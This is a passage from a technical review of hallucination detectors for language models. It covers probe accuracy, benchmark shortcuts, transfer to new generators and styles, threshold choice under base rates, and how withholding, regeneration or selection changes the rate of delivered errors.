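The drop is large, though 0.62 is still somewhat better than guessing. Some of the drop may have nothing to do with the embedded answers, because the second run also replaced errors that ChatGPT had written on request with the model's natural mistakes, which can be harder for a trained detector to find. The other apparent large drops come from comparing different datasets, such as HaluEval with RAGTruth, so differences in the task and labels could also contribute.

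TxtEmb's high score is also limited as evidence, because the control uses the reference answer. The score indicates that the input text contains enough information to recover the labels, but not that a particular detector used it. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval even with the answer available.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu single out SAPLMA and DRIFT as the reliable methods on HaluBench. Both train a classifier on labelled answers. SAPLMA reads one hidden state, and DRIFT looks at how the hidden states change between layers. For each of four layers in the upper part of the model, DRIFT averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens. It then compares every pair of layers, a and b:

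features = [h_b − h_a, cosine similarity of h_a and h_b, length of h_b − h_a]

Four layers make six pairs, and each hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so DRIFT's classifier receives 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 numbers per answer. This detail helped little, since DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models, and a version of DRIFT that simply joined the layers did just as well.

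Wording may explain part of the detectors' success on HaluBench. The TxtEmb control scored 0.77 there, although the paper also says it was at chance on freely generated answers. HaMI, PRISM and activation variance did much better than chance on this dataset, as did SAPLMA and DRIFT.

On RAGTruth, SAPLMA and DRIFT were no better than guessing. The researchers report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there, but their results include 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM. In OpenHalDet, which used different generators and labels, SAPLMA averaged an AUROC of 0.70 on answers based on retrieved documents, so the failure may be specific to this test.

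The audit also reports two conflicting AUROCs for DRIFT on MedHallu, one of the datasets with answers in the input. It is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a table meant to verify high scores. The warning about embedded answers is still sound, and anyone can check a benchmark for them by reading the exact text given to the model. The ranking of detectors needs to be independently replicated before anyone relies on it.

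### A probe trained on Hindi or English and tested on Hinglish

People who speak Hindi and English often mix them in one sentence, a style known as Hinglish. Singh tested whether a probe trained on questions in one language would still work when the prompt mixed the two. He took 2,242 Hindi questions with supporting passages and aimed to replace 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones. The grammar and function words stayed in Hindi.

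Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B then answered the Hindi and Hinglish questions, along with 1,190 English ones. Singh counted an answer as faithful if its word-overlap F1 with the reference answer was at least 0.5. The table gives the AUROC on Hinglish for probes that read the last token of the answer.

| Model | Trained on English | Trained on Hindi | Trained on Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
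| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.924 | 0.963 | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.981 |

Probes trained on English scored at most 0.05 lower than probes trained on Hinglish. Probes that read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored between 0.876 and 0.953 after training on the other languages. The mixed-language format did not destroy the signal the probes had learned.

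That signal may not be truthfulness, however, because a probe could do well partly by recognising the language of the answer. The rule would count a correct English answer as hallucinated if the reference were in Hindi, since the two would share no words. The labels look suspicious because Mistral's share of faithful answers was 60.9% in English but below 1% in Hindi and Hinglish. Only 17 of its 2,242 Hindi answers counted as faithful, and an AUROC based on so few is also imprecise.

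The Hindi-trained probes had another advantage, because each Hinglish question was an altered version of a Hindi question in their training data. They could have learned which passages and questions tend to produce errors. That might explain why two of them did better on Hinglish than probes trained on Hinglish, which Singh tested on questions left out of training. A fairer test would keep all versions of a question in either the training data or the test data.

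### Choosing a format to help the detector

Some researchers change the input to make hallucinations easier to detect. In *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues use prompts to create training data for a detector called PALE. They give a strong language model, such as GPT-4o, the same question with two instructions, one asking for a truthful answer and the other for a hallucinated one. A verification step filters the results, so nobody has to label thousands of answers by hand.

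An open model then reads each question and answer, and PALE records its hidden state, z. PALE treats the truthful and hallucinated examples as two clouds of points, each with an average position μ and a covariance matrix C that describes its spread. It measures how far a new answer is from each cloud with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the spread into account:

MD(z; μ, C) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)]

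risk = MD to the truthful cloud − MD to the hallucinated cloud

The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, but this version matches its explanation that higher scores mean greater risk. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, 3. If the truthful examples average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the distance to them is 3/2, or 1.5. If the hallucinated examples average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance to them is 2/1, or 2. The risk is 1.5 − 2, or −0.5, so PALE would treat the answer as more likely to be truthful, even though 3 is closer to 5 than to 0.

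The researchers report that PALE beat a competitive earlier detector by 6.55%. They took their test questions from four question-answering datasets and counted an answer as truthful if an automated measure rated it similar enough to the reference answer. PALE's training errors are induced, like HaluEval's, so PALE needs the same check on natural errors.

As Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it, PRISM adds a prompt about truth to the text that the scoring model reads and trains a classifier on the resulting hidden state. Directing the model towards truthfulness should make the relevant information easier for the classifier to find. In their audit, PRISM had a lower AUROC than SAPLMA on all four datasets in the table above, so the prompt brought no visible benefit. But they used their own re-implementation and elsewhere describe PRISM differently, as a method that combines internal signals,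 so their scores may not reflect how well the original works.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) go further and learn the added input through training. They insert a few trainable vectors among those that represent the question and answer. These vectors replace extra tokens but don't have to correspond to words. Training adjusts the vectors and a linear probe together and leaves the language model unchanged. With five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, training sets 5 × 4,096 + 4,096 + 1 = 24,577 numbers.

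The researchers compared this method with an ordinary linear probe on TriviaQA, grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). They labelled answers by matching them to the reference answers. Each cell gives the ordinary probe's AUROC, followed by PEP's.

| Generator | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
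| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.84 |

The gain was statistically reliable in all nine cases except Qwen3-0.6B on MedQA. Placing the vectors only at the beginning, where they can influence every later hidden state, worked best in six cases.

This experiment is good evidence that the scoring input can affect detector accuracy even when the answers stay the same. It doesn't show how much an ordinary template change would matter, because the vectors were trained specifically to help the probe. Some of the gain could also come from a more flexible detector, since PEP has more trainable parameters than the ordinary probe. Mrykhin and Malykh leave comparisons with stronger probes to future work.

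PEP takes much more computation to train than the ordinary probe. Training with five vectors took about 85 minutes on one graphics processor for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. The learned input also seems to suit only the kind of question it was trained on. When the researchers trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B, PEP's AUROC was 0.63 on TriviaQA, 0.53 on MedQA and 0.52 on GSM8K. The ordinary probe scored 0.55, 0.51 and 0.57.

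## Do detectors still work on other models and other writing styles?

PEP's learned input worked poorly on new kinds of questions, and many other detectors have the same problem. Operators often keep the old detector when they replace the model behind a chatbot. The new model may write longer answers or hedge more, and users may start asking it about other subjects. Each of these changes can shift the detector's scores even if the answers are just as truthful.

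### How scores shift when truthfulness does not

**A new generator** has its own wording and token probabilities. Suppose two models both write that Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911, but one gives the year a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.7. The negative logarithms are 0.01 and 0.36, so the same true claim gets a much higher risk score when it comes from the second model. Hidden states are even less comparable, because a number in one model's hidden state has no fixed meaning in another's. MIND needs a separate classifier trained on each generator's hidden states, so its similar scores across OpenHalDet's four generators don't test whether a detector trained on one model works on another.

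**A new style** changes how an answer states the same facts. "It was probably 1911" is as correct as "1911", but it has more tokens, and the model could have chosen many other words instead of "probably". A detector that partly measures length, as EigenScore seems to, will give higher scores to a model that writes longer answers.

**A new subject or task** changes which words are rare and which errors are common. For example, a model may assign a lower probability to a true claim about an obscure chemist than to a popular falsehood about Curie. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes how misleading associations in training data can make a model confident in wrong answers, so methods that measure uncertainty would miss more errors in some subjects than in others.

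The model and the writing style usually change together, both in practice and in research, so when a detector fails on a new dataset, the cause could be the model, the style, the subject, or a different rule for labelling the answers.

### Hedged, irrelevant and unfinished answers

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) wrote answers from templates so they could change one property at a time. They started with correct responses such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438," then changed the number, added a word such as "probably", paired the response with a different question, repeated it with conflicting answers, or cut it off early. The questions covered multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list.

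Llama-3.1-8B read each question and response, and the researchers calculated three scores from its internal numbers. None of the scores requires training.

- The hidden score measures the volume that the tokens' hidden states span. If H is a matrix with one row for each of m tokens, the score is (1/m) × ln det(HHᵀ). EigenScore uses a similar formula, but compares several answers instead of the tokens within one.
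- Matrix entropy measures how evenly the hidden states spread over different directions. It is −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …), where each q is one eigenvalue's share of the total for HHᵀ.
- The attention score measures how strongly each token's attention falls on itself, averaged over the response.

The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each change, with all three subjects combined.

| Change to the correct response | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
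|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedging word added | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Response to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repeated with conflicting answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three scores detected hedges in correct answers better than they detected wrong numbers. Flagging irrelevant or unfinished answers may be useful, but flagging hedges could do harm. If a new model improves by saying "probably" whenever it is unsure, such a detector could raise more false alarms.

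An AUROC of 0.03 means the hidden score almost always ranked a self-contradictory response as safer than a correct one. Reversing the score would fix this but make it fail on irrelevant responses. The real figures are probably somewhat less extreme, because Yeats and colleagues reported the best of 32 layers for each entry. They also used one model and only numerical answers.

The hidden score's AUROC for wrong numbers also varied by subject. It was 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting, but only 0.57 with the three combined. Combining subjects can lower an AUROC. For example, if a correct and a wrong answer score 0.1 and 0.3 in history, and 0.6 and 0.8 in multiplication, the AUROC is 1 within each subject. With both combined it is 0.75, because the wrong history answer scores lower than the correct multiplication answer.

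The researchers corrected for this by comparing each response with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the response, then calculated the score f for the original and for all six copies:

normalised score = (f − average of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies

If the original scores 4 and its copies average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is −2, which suggests a correct answer. The copies share the original's subject, wording and length, so most of the influence of those features on the score cancels out. The correction raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 for small errors across all three subjects. It is harder to apply to ordinary prose, because software would have to find each claim and choose plausible alternatives to it, such as other cities for "Curie was born in Warsaw".

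### A shortcut in RAGTruth

Combining different tasks can also make a detector look better than it is. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this problem with ReDeEP, then a leading detector for retrieval-augmented generation. ReDeEP measures how strongly the generator attends to the supplied text and how much its layers draw on what it learned in training. Its better version had an AUROC of 0.746 on Llama-2-7B's answers in RAGTruth.

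Besides question answering, RAGTruth includes summarisation and a task called data-to-text, in which the model describes a business from structured data. The published figures imply that 123 of Llama-2-7B's 150 data-to-text responses in the test set were hallucinated, compared with 52 of 150 answers to questions and 51 of 150 summaries. A program could therefore do fairly well by flagging every data-to-text response and nothing else:

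- recall = 123/226 = 54%
- false-positive rate = 27/224 = 12%
- AUROC = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate)/2 = 0.71

This rule doesn't use the answer, yet it did slightly better than SAPLMA (0.70) and almost as well as ReDeEP. A simple probe also identified the data-to-text task from hidden states with no errors, so a detector that uses hidden states can learn the shortcut even if no one intends it to.

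Testing each task separately removes the shortcut. The simpler version of ReDeEP scored 0.73 overall, but its AUROCs on the separate tasks were 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. A plain logistic regression on hidden states reached 0.69, 0.64 and 0.66 on the same tasks, so hidden states contain some useful information. Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame the dataset, and they note that *RAGTruth* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports results by task.

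The researchers then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.55, ReDeEP 0.52 and the logistic regression 0.51, and two other classifiers scored 0.50 and 0.48. Training on one RAGTruth task and testing on another gave AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.65. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its settings still need tuning. On Llama-3-8B's answers in a third dataset, Dolly, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

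This is strong evidence that an operator shouldn't move one of these five detectors to a new dataset without testing it there. The study didn't test judges or entailment models, so this evidence doesn't apply to them. Some of the drop could come from a different definition of hallucination, since people marked unsupported words in RAGTruth, while a Llama-3-70B judge compared each SQuAD answer with a reference.

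### Agreement with people across datasets

Detectors that read only text can also depend on the dataset. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined six types of metric on four datasets, with 37 language models and five decoding methods (rules for choosing each next token). It compares the metrics with existing labels only on Begin (three dialogue datasets in which people labelled responses for faithfulness to a source) and two parts of HaluEval.

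| Metric | Begin: CMU-DoG | Begin: TopicalChat | Begin: Wizard of Wikipedia | HaluEval: dialogue | HaluEval: questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Critic (classifier trained on dialogue) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Q² (turns the response into questions and compares the answers) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
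| K-BERTScore (similarity to the source) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Random scores would get about 0.5. The judge and Critic figures are F1 scores averaged over the two labels, while the others are areas under the precision-recall curve, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The judge had the best average and the steadiest results. The paper calls it GPT-4, but the appendix lists it as GPT-4o-mini. An ensemble of five metrics had a close average of 0.72, but its results ranged from 0.42 to 0.96.

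Critic did well on Begin's dialogues but no better than chance on HaluEval's. Both tests use dialogues, so a change of task can't fully explain the difference. Begin's responses came from older models such as GPT-2 and T5, while ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors on request. Critic may have learned to recognize the kinds of mistakes older models make.

Some of the better scores are also misleading. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, the UniEval metric labelled every response as hallucinated. Most responses in those datasets were, so its labels mostly matched human judgments even though it didn't distinguish hallucinated responses from the rest.

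The researchers had no human labels for the 37 models, so they could compare the metrics with each other but not establish which was right. The metrics often disagreed. Gemma models, for example, tended to decline questions, which lowered their K-BERTScore but improved their ratings from Critic and the judge. An operator who switched to a Gemma model could therefore see hallucinations rise by one metric and fall by another. Changing the decoding method also shifted nearly all the metrics. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that methods favouring the most probable text produce fewer hallucinations than random sampling.

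### Reading every answer with the same model

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses a second model, called the observer, to read the source, the question and the finished answer. The detector averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens and reduces the average to 512 numbers. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the answer contains something the source doesn't support. The detector needs the generator's answer but not its hidden states, so it also works on closed commercial models.

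The detector was trained on 15,090 human-labelled RAGTruth responses and tested on another 2,700. Its AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on which of four observers it used. Asking each observer whether the answer had unsupported content gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728. This comparison used just one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

All six generators in the test set had also written training responses. To imitate a new generator, the researchers removed one generator's responses at a time from the training data and retrained the detector. Their strictest version also kept every test prompt out of training. The AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, ranging from −0.018 to +0.013 for individual generators. This is good evidence that the detector works about as well on generators it wasn't trained on. But all six generators date from 2023, and their writing may be more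 similar to each other's than to a 2026 model's.

Differences among RAGTruth's tasks and generators also inflate this detector's score, though much less than they inflate ReDeEP's. With the best observer, the AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.859 when it is computed within each of the three tasks and then averaged, and to 0.857 when the same is done for the six generators. Answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only answers of similar length lowers the detector's AUROC only to 0.881.

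Without retraining, the detector transferred unevenly to HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. These are better than the near-random results on SQuAD, possibly because the detector averages over the whole answer, while the logistic regression that Dubanowska and colleagues tested uses only the last token. In the observers, averaging beat using a single token by at least 0.07 in every layer tested. HaluEval's deliberate errors may also be easier to detect, and neither team tested both designs on the same new dataset.

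A probe trained for one observer won't work with another, and even loading the same observer at a different numerical precision lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. A software update that changes the observer or its precision could therefore weaken or break the detector, even if the generator stays the same.

*HalluEntity* (2025) also varied the model that reads the text. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues labelled 18,785 short units, such as names and dates, in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, counting a unit as hallucinated if the fact it expressed was false. They then used 17 open models to compute token probabilities for the same biographies and turned those probabilities into risk scores in five ways.

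The choice of method mattered more than the model family. With Llama3-8B, plain token probability had an AUROC of 0.57, while Focus, which scores only informative words and gives a higher risk score to those that depend on earlier doubtful words, reached 0.78. Using a larger model from the same family usually improved the AUROC by less than 0.01. This is encouraging for anyone choosing a scoring model, but GPT-3.5 wrote every biography, so the results don't show whether a detector works on text from other models.

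A word's position in the sentence also affected the scores. Of the first six words in a sentence, 9% were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Plain token probability gave more false alarms at the start of sentences and missed more hallucinations at the end. A generator that puts its facts in a different order could therefore change both error rates.

Detectors trained on text may keep some of their accuracy when the task changes. *Enoki* (2026) used the same biographies to test two language models fine-tuned on RAGTruth, and they had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.72. GPT-5.2 reached 0.78 with only a prompt, and the paper's own fact-by-fact checker reached 0.80. The smaller, fine-tuned models therefore did better than chance on a new task, but not as well as a strong general model.

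### Errors that different models insert

*HalluPeer* gives the most stable results across models. It used a language model to rewrite sentences in peer reviews from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, adding errors about the reviewed papers. It then fine-tuned a Qwen3-32B detector on errors inserted by another copy of Qwen3-32B and tested it on errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B.

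| Conference | Errors from Qwen | Errors from Mistral | Errors from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.898 | 0.878 | 0.917 |
| ICLR 2024 | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.892 |

None of these F1 scores for whole reviews changed by more than 0.02. Training on one conference and testing on the other also worked, with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.86.

This test is narrower than changing the model that generates a chatbot's answers. People wrote the rest of each review, and all three models followed the same instructions to add the same types of error. A detector could therefore work partly by recognising that a model had edited a sentence, whichever model it was.

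Detectors built for other subjects did little better than chance on these reviews. Four general-purpose verifiers, including entailment models, correctly classified about 51% or 52% of whole NeurIPS reviews, half of which contained inserted errors. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B was right 90% of the time. Specialised training therefore helped a great deal, but these scores don't show how well the detector handles naturally occurring errors.

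### Why a ranking can transfer when a threshold does not

If a new generator raises every score equally, the ranking stays the same but more correct answers cross the threshold, as with a new template. If the new generator hallucinates less often, each flag is also less likely to be right, even if the scores for correct and hallucinated answers don't change.

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in *Grounding Probes* had an F1 of 0.76 on the whole RAGTruth test set but only about 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Its ranking was somewhat worse for these two models, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82, but its F1 was low mainly because they hallucinated in only 9.3% and 10.2% of their responses. A detector with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 0.80 if half the answers were hallucinated and 0.44 if a tenth were.

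The training method helps explain why 0.5 is a poor threshold here. Rathmayr and colleagues gave hallucinated and correct responses equal total weight, as if half of all responses were hallucinated. If the resulting score p is accurate under that assumption, the probability of a hallucination at a base rate b is:

probability = p·b / [p·b + (1 − p)·(1 − b)]

At a 10% base rate, a score of 0.5 means a 10% probability of hallucination, and the score has to reach 0.9 before that probability is 50%. An operator who knows the new base rate can correct for this without retraining the detector, but the correction doesn't fix scores that have shifted for other reasons, such as a change in writing style.

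*HalluPeer*'s test on real reviews shows how large the effect can be. Two experts read 1,161 genuine NeurIPS reviews, written by people, and found 20 with hallucinations, meaning claims that the reviewed paper didn't support. The detector had trained only on artificial errors in ICLR reviews. It flagged 272 of the real reviews, including all 20 with hallucinations:

- recall = 20/20 = 100%
- false-positive rate = 252/1,141 = 22.1%
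- precision = 20/272 = 7.4%

A detector with the same training was tested on NeurIPS reviews, half of which contained artificial errors. It had a precision of 87%, a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of about 13%. At the real base rate of 1.7%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 10%. The lower base rate therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop in precision, and additional false alarms account for the rest.

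Recall and the false-positive rate both rose on the real reviews, as happens when a threshold is too low for the new scores. With only 20 hallucinations, though, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 83% to 100%, so the rise in recall could be chance. The test shows that a detector trained on artificial errors can find human mistakes, but because people wrote these reviews, it doesn't show how well the detector would work on reviews by a new language model.

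Most flags were also wrong in a separate check, where the experts confirmed 11 of 200 flagged passages from a larger set of real reviews. Some false alarms were passages in which the reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper itself.

The detector would still save work, since someone could read 272 reviews instead of 1,161 without missing any of the 20 known errors. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a judge, found 17 of them with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or about three false alarms, so its precision was about 85%. The judge is much better for an editor who can't check hundreds of flags but can accept a few misses.

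After changing the generator, an operator should label a sample of the new model's answers and choose the detector's threshold again. When hallucinations are rare, the sample gives a better estimate of the false-positive rate than of recall, because it contains few hallucinations. A random sample of 300 reviews from the *HalluPeer* test would contain about five reviews with hallucinations. The operator can instead flag a fixed share of answers, such as the 5% with the highest scores. This keeps the number of checks steady and depends only on how the detector ranks the answers, but a smaller share of flags will be correct if the new model hallucinates less.

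## Does detecting hallucinations make them rarer?

Choosing a good threshold is not enough to protect readers. Li and colleagues score detectors by AUROC and running time, neither of which measures how many false answers people end up reading. Measuring that requires separating two rates. The generation rate is the share of hallucinated answers among all those the generator writes, and the delivered rate is the share among those that reach the reader.

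If the operator only logs a detector's flags, the generator hallucinates as often as before, and the hallucinations still reach readers. The operator can make them reach readers less often by withholding flagged answers, asking the generator again, choosing among several answers, or editing. Making the generator hallucinate less often requires changing the generator itself, for example by training it on the detector's signal.

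Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, 200 of them hallucinated, and the detector has 70% recall and a 15% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Correct | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 54% of the flags are right, and 60 hallucinations have no flag at all.

### Warnings shown to the reader

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write that flagging a faulty answer changes nothing for the reader. This is true if nobody sees the flag, but if the chatbot displays it as a warning, the effect depends on how often readers act on it.

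Let a be the share of flagged answers that readers check, and assume they always find the error when there is one. The number of hallucinations that still mislead someone is then:

200 × (1 − 0.7a)

If readers check half the flagged answers, 130 hallucinations still get through. If they check all of them, 60 do.

In practice, a may not stay constant. In this example, 120 of the 260 warnings are false, so a reader who checks a few and finds nothing wrong could reasonably start ignoring warnings. Readers might also trust an answer more because it has no warning, although 8% of answers without warnings are wrong. The experiments below grade texts, not readers' decisions, so they don't measure the size of either effect.

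### Withholding flagged answers

If the operator withholds all 260 flagged answers, readers receive 740 answers with 60 errors. The delivered rate falls from 20% to 8.1%. Coverage, the share of questions that still get an answer, falls to 74%, and readers lose 120 correct answers. For a base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f:

delivered rate = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Whether this is an improvement depends on the denominator. Accuracy rises from 80% to 91.9% among delivered answers, but the share of all 1,000 questions that get a correct answer falls from 80% to 68%. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that correcting answers and withholding them can both raise measured accuracy, but under different denominators.

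Mulakkayala and colleagues report figures that allow the same calculation on real answers. They fine-tuned a Llama-2-13B detector on RAGTruth and ran it on the 2,700 test responses. Human annotators had, independently of the detector, marked 943 of these (34.9%) as containing unsupported content. The detector flagged 740 of those and 176 clean ones. Withholding every flagged response would leave 1,784 responses (66%), of which 203 (11.4%) contain unsupported content. This rate is somewhat optimistic because the detector was the best of five training runs.

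In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested withholding answers while the model was still writing them. Their probe scores each token for the risk that it belongs to a fabricated entity, such as a name, date or citation. To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet extract the entities from long answers and search the web for each one. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia-based passages, this labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

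An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, so averaging can't hide a single doubtful token. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trained small add-on weights inside the model had 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers, had an AUROC of 0.71.

The researchers tested withholding on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As soon as the probe's score for any token passed the threshold, the system stopped writing and replied with something like "I don't know". Responses were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, independently of the probe. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions, and fewer than 30% of those attempts were correct. Lowering the threshold raised accuracy on the attempted questions for every model tested.

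Obeso and colleagues say that meaningfully reducing hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for real use. Llama-3.3-70B gave fewer than 24 correct answers per 100 questions to begin with, so losing half would leave fewer than 12.

### Asking the generator again

An operator who wants to answer every question can replace the 260 flagged answers with new ones. If 20% of the new answers are wrong and nobody checks them, they contain 52 errors. Adding the 60 that the detector missed gives 112 errors in 1,000 answers, or 11.2%.

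But a 20% error rate is probably too optimistic. The generator got 54% of the questions selected by the detector wrong the first time, and they may well be just as hard for it the second time. If half of the new answers are wrong, they contain 130 errors and the delivered error rate is 19.0%, barely better than doing nothing. Some of those errors also replace correct answers.

Running the detector on the new answers helps. Suppose half of them are wrong, the detector works as well as before, and the operator withholds any answer flagged a second time. About 39 wrong and 110 correct replacements pass, so 11.1% of delivered answers are wrong and 89% of questions get an answer. Further attempts would raise coverage, but they would also create more chances for errors that the detector can't catch.

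*OSCAR* (2026) regenerates only the doubtful parts of an answer. It uses diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text instead of writing strictly from left to right. OSCAR generates an answer several times, finds the positions where the versions disagree, masks them, and fills them in again.

With LLaDA-8B, this raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 51.0% to 61.4% on TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 43.6% on HotpotQA. On a third dataset, CommQA, the score stayed at 85.4%. These scores come from comparing the model's answers with reference answers, so they don't depend on the detector.

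*OSCAR*'s error counts suggest that most detectable errors survived regeneration. LLaDA-8B got 245 TriviaQA answers wrong at first. In 38 of these, the versions agreed on the same error, leaving 207 that the detector could in principle find. The figures imply a test of 500 questions, so a gain of 10.4 points means about 52 fewer wrong answers, a net reduction equal to only about a quarter of the 207. *OSCAR* suggests using retrieval to fix the 38 confident errors, because the model lacks the knowledge to correct them.

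The operator can also tell the generator what the detector found. *KG-Guard* (2026) checks answers to questions about a graph of facts. It sends the model its last response with a list of the flagged items and asks it to revise. The model could simply delete every flagged item, including correct ones, so a fall in errors alone wouldn't show that the answers had improved. The paper measures recall as well as precision, which would reveal a loss of correct items.

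### Choosing among several answers

The system can also generate several answers for every question and deliver the one with the lowest risk score. Coverage stays at 100%, but the delivered answer can be correct only if at least one of the candidates is. If all ten answers date Marie Curie's chemistry prize to 1908 instead of 1911, even a perfect detector can't choose a correct one.

*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) measured this limit by calculating the share of correct answers among the other samples for questions on which the default answer was hallucinated. The larger that share, the more selection reduced the hallucination rate. The reduction was smallest for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where most of the other samples were also wrong.

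A detector can also guide the choice before an answer is complete. In beam search, the system keeps several partial answers, extends each of them, scores the results and drops the worst. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, used hallucination detectors to provide the scores. Their own detector uses this formula:

HalluGuard = det(K) + ln σ − ln κ²

K is a matrix that describes how similarly the model's outputs for slightly different inputs respond to changes in its weights. The paper treats a large determinant as a sign that the model can represent the right answer. κ is the ratio of K's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and a high value indicates instability. σ is the largest factor by which one generation step can amplify a small disturbance. If K has eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and σ is 2, the score is 4 + 0.69 − 2.77 = 1.92.

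According to the paper, a high determinant is good and a high σ is bad, yet both raise the score. It therefore isn't clear from the formula whether a high score means high or low risk.

The test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of math problems, and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural, a set of varied instructions. The table shows final accuracy, which doesn't depend on the detector's score.

| Method | MATH-500 | Natural |
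|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| Search with HalluGuard | 81.0% | 71.0% |
| Search with an energy score | 78.0% | 68.6% |
| Search with perplexity | 77.1% | 67.5% |
| Search with SelfCheckGPT | 74.0% | 65.7% |
| Search with semantic entropy | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| Search with FActScore | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Search with P(True) | 67.1% | 68.2% |

HalluGuard reduced the error rate the most on both benchmarks, from 27.3% to 19.0% on MATH-500 and from 44.8% to 29.0% on Natural. But every detector reduced the error rate on Natural by at least ten points, so much of the improvement there may come from trying more candidates. HalluGuard beat the next-best detector by 2.4 points on Natural and 3.0 on MATH-500. The comparison doesn't include a search without a detector, which would show how much the detectors' scores add.

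On MATH-500, three detectors did worse than the ordinary prompt. This may be because selection requires ranking candidates for the same question, while AUROC usually compares answers to different questions. A detector that recognises hard problems can have a high AUROC without helping to choose between two solutions to one problem. Semantic entropy in its usual form gives every answer to a question the same score.

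These results also provide little evidence about fabricated facts. Zeng and colleagues attribute about 98% of the wrong answers on MATH-500 and 89% of those on Natural to faulty reasoning.

### Editing with or without evidence

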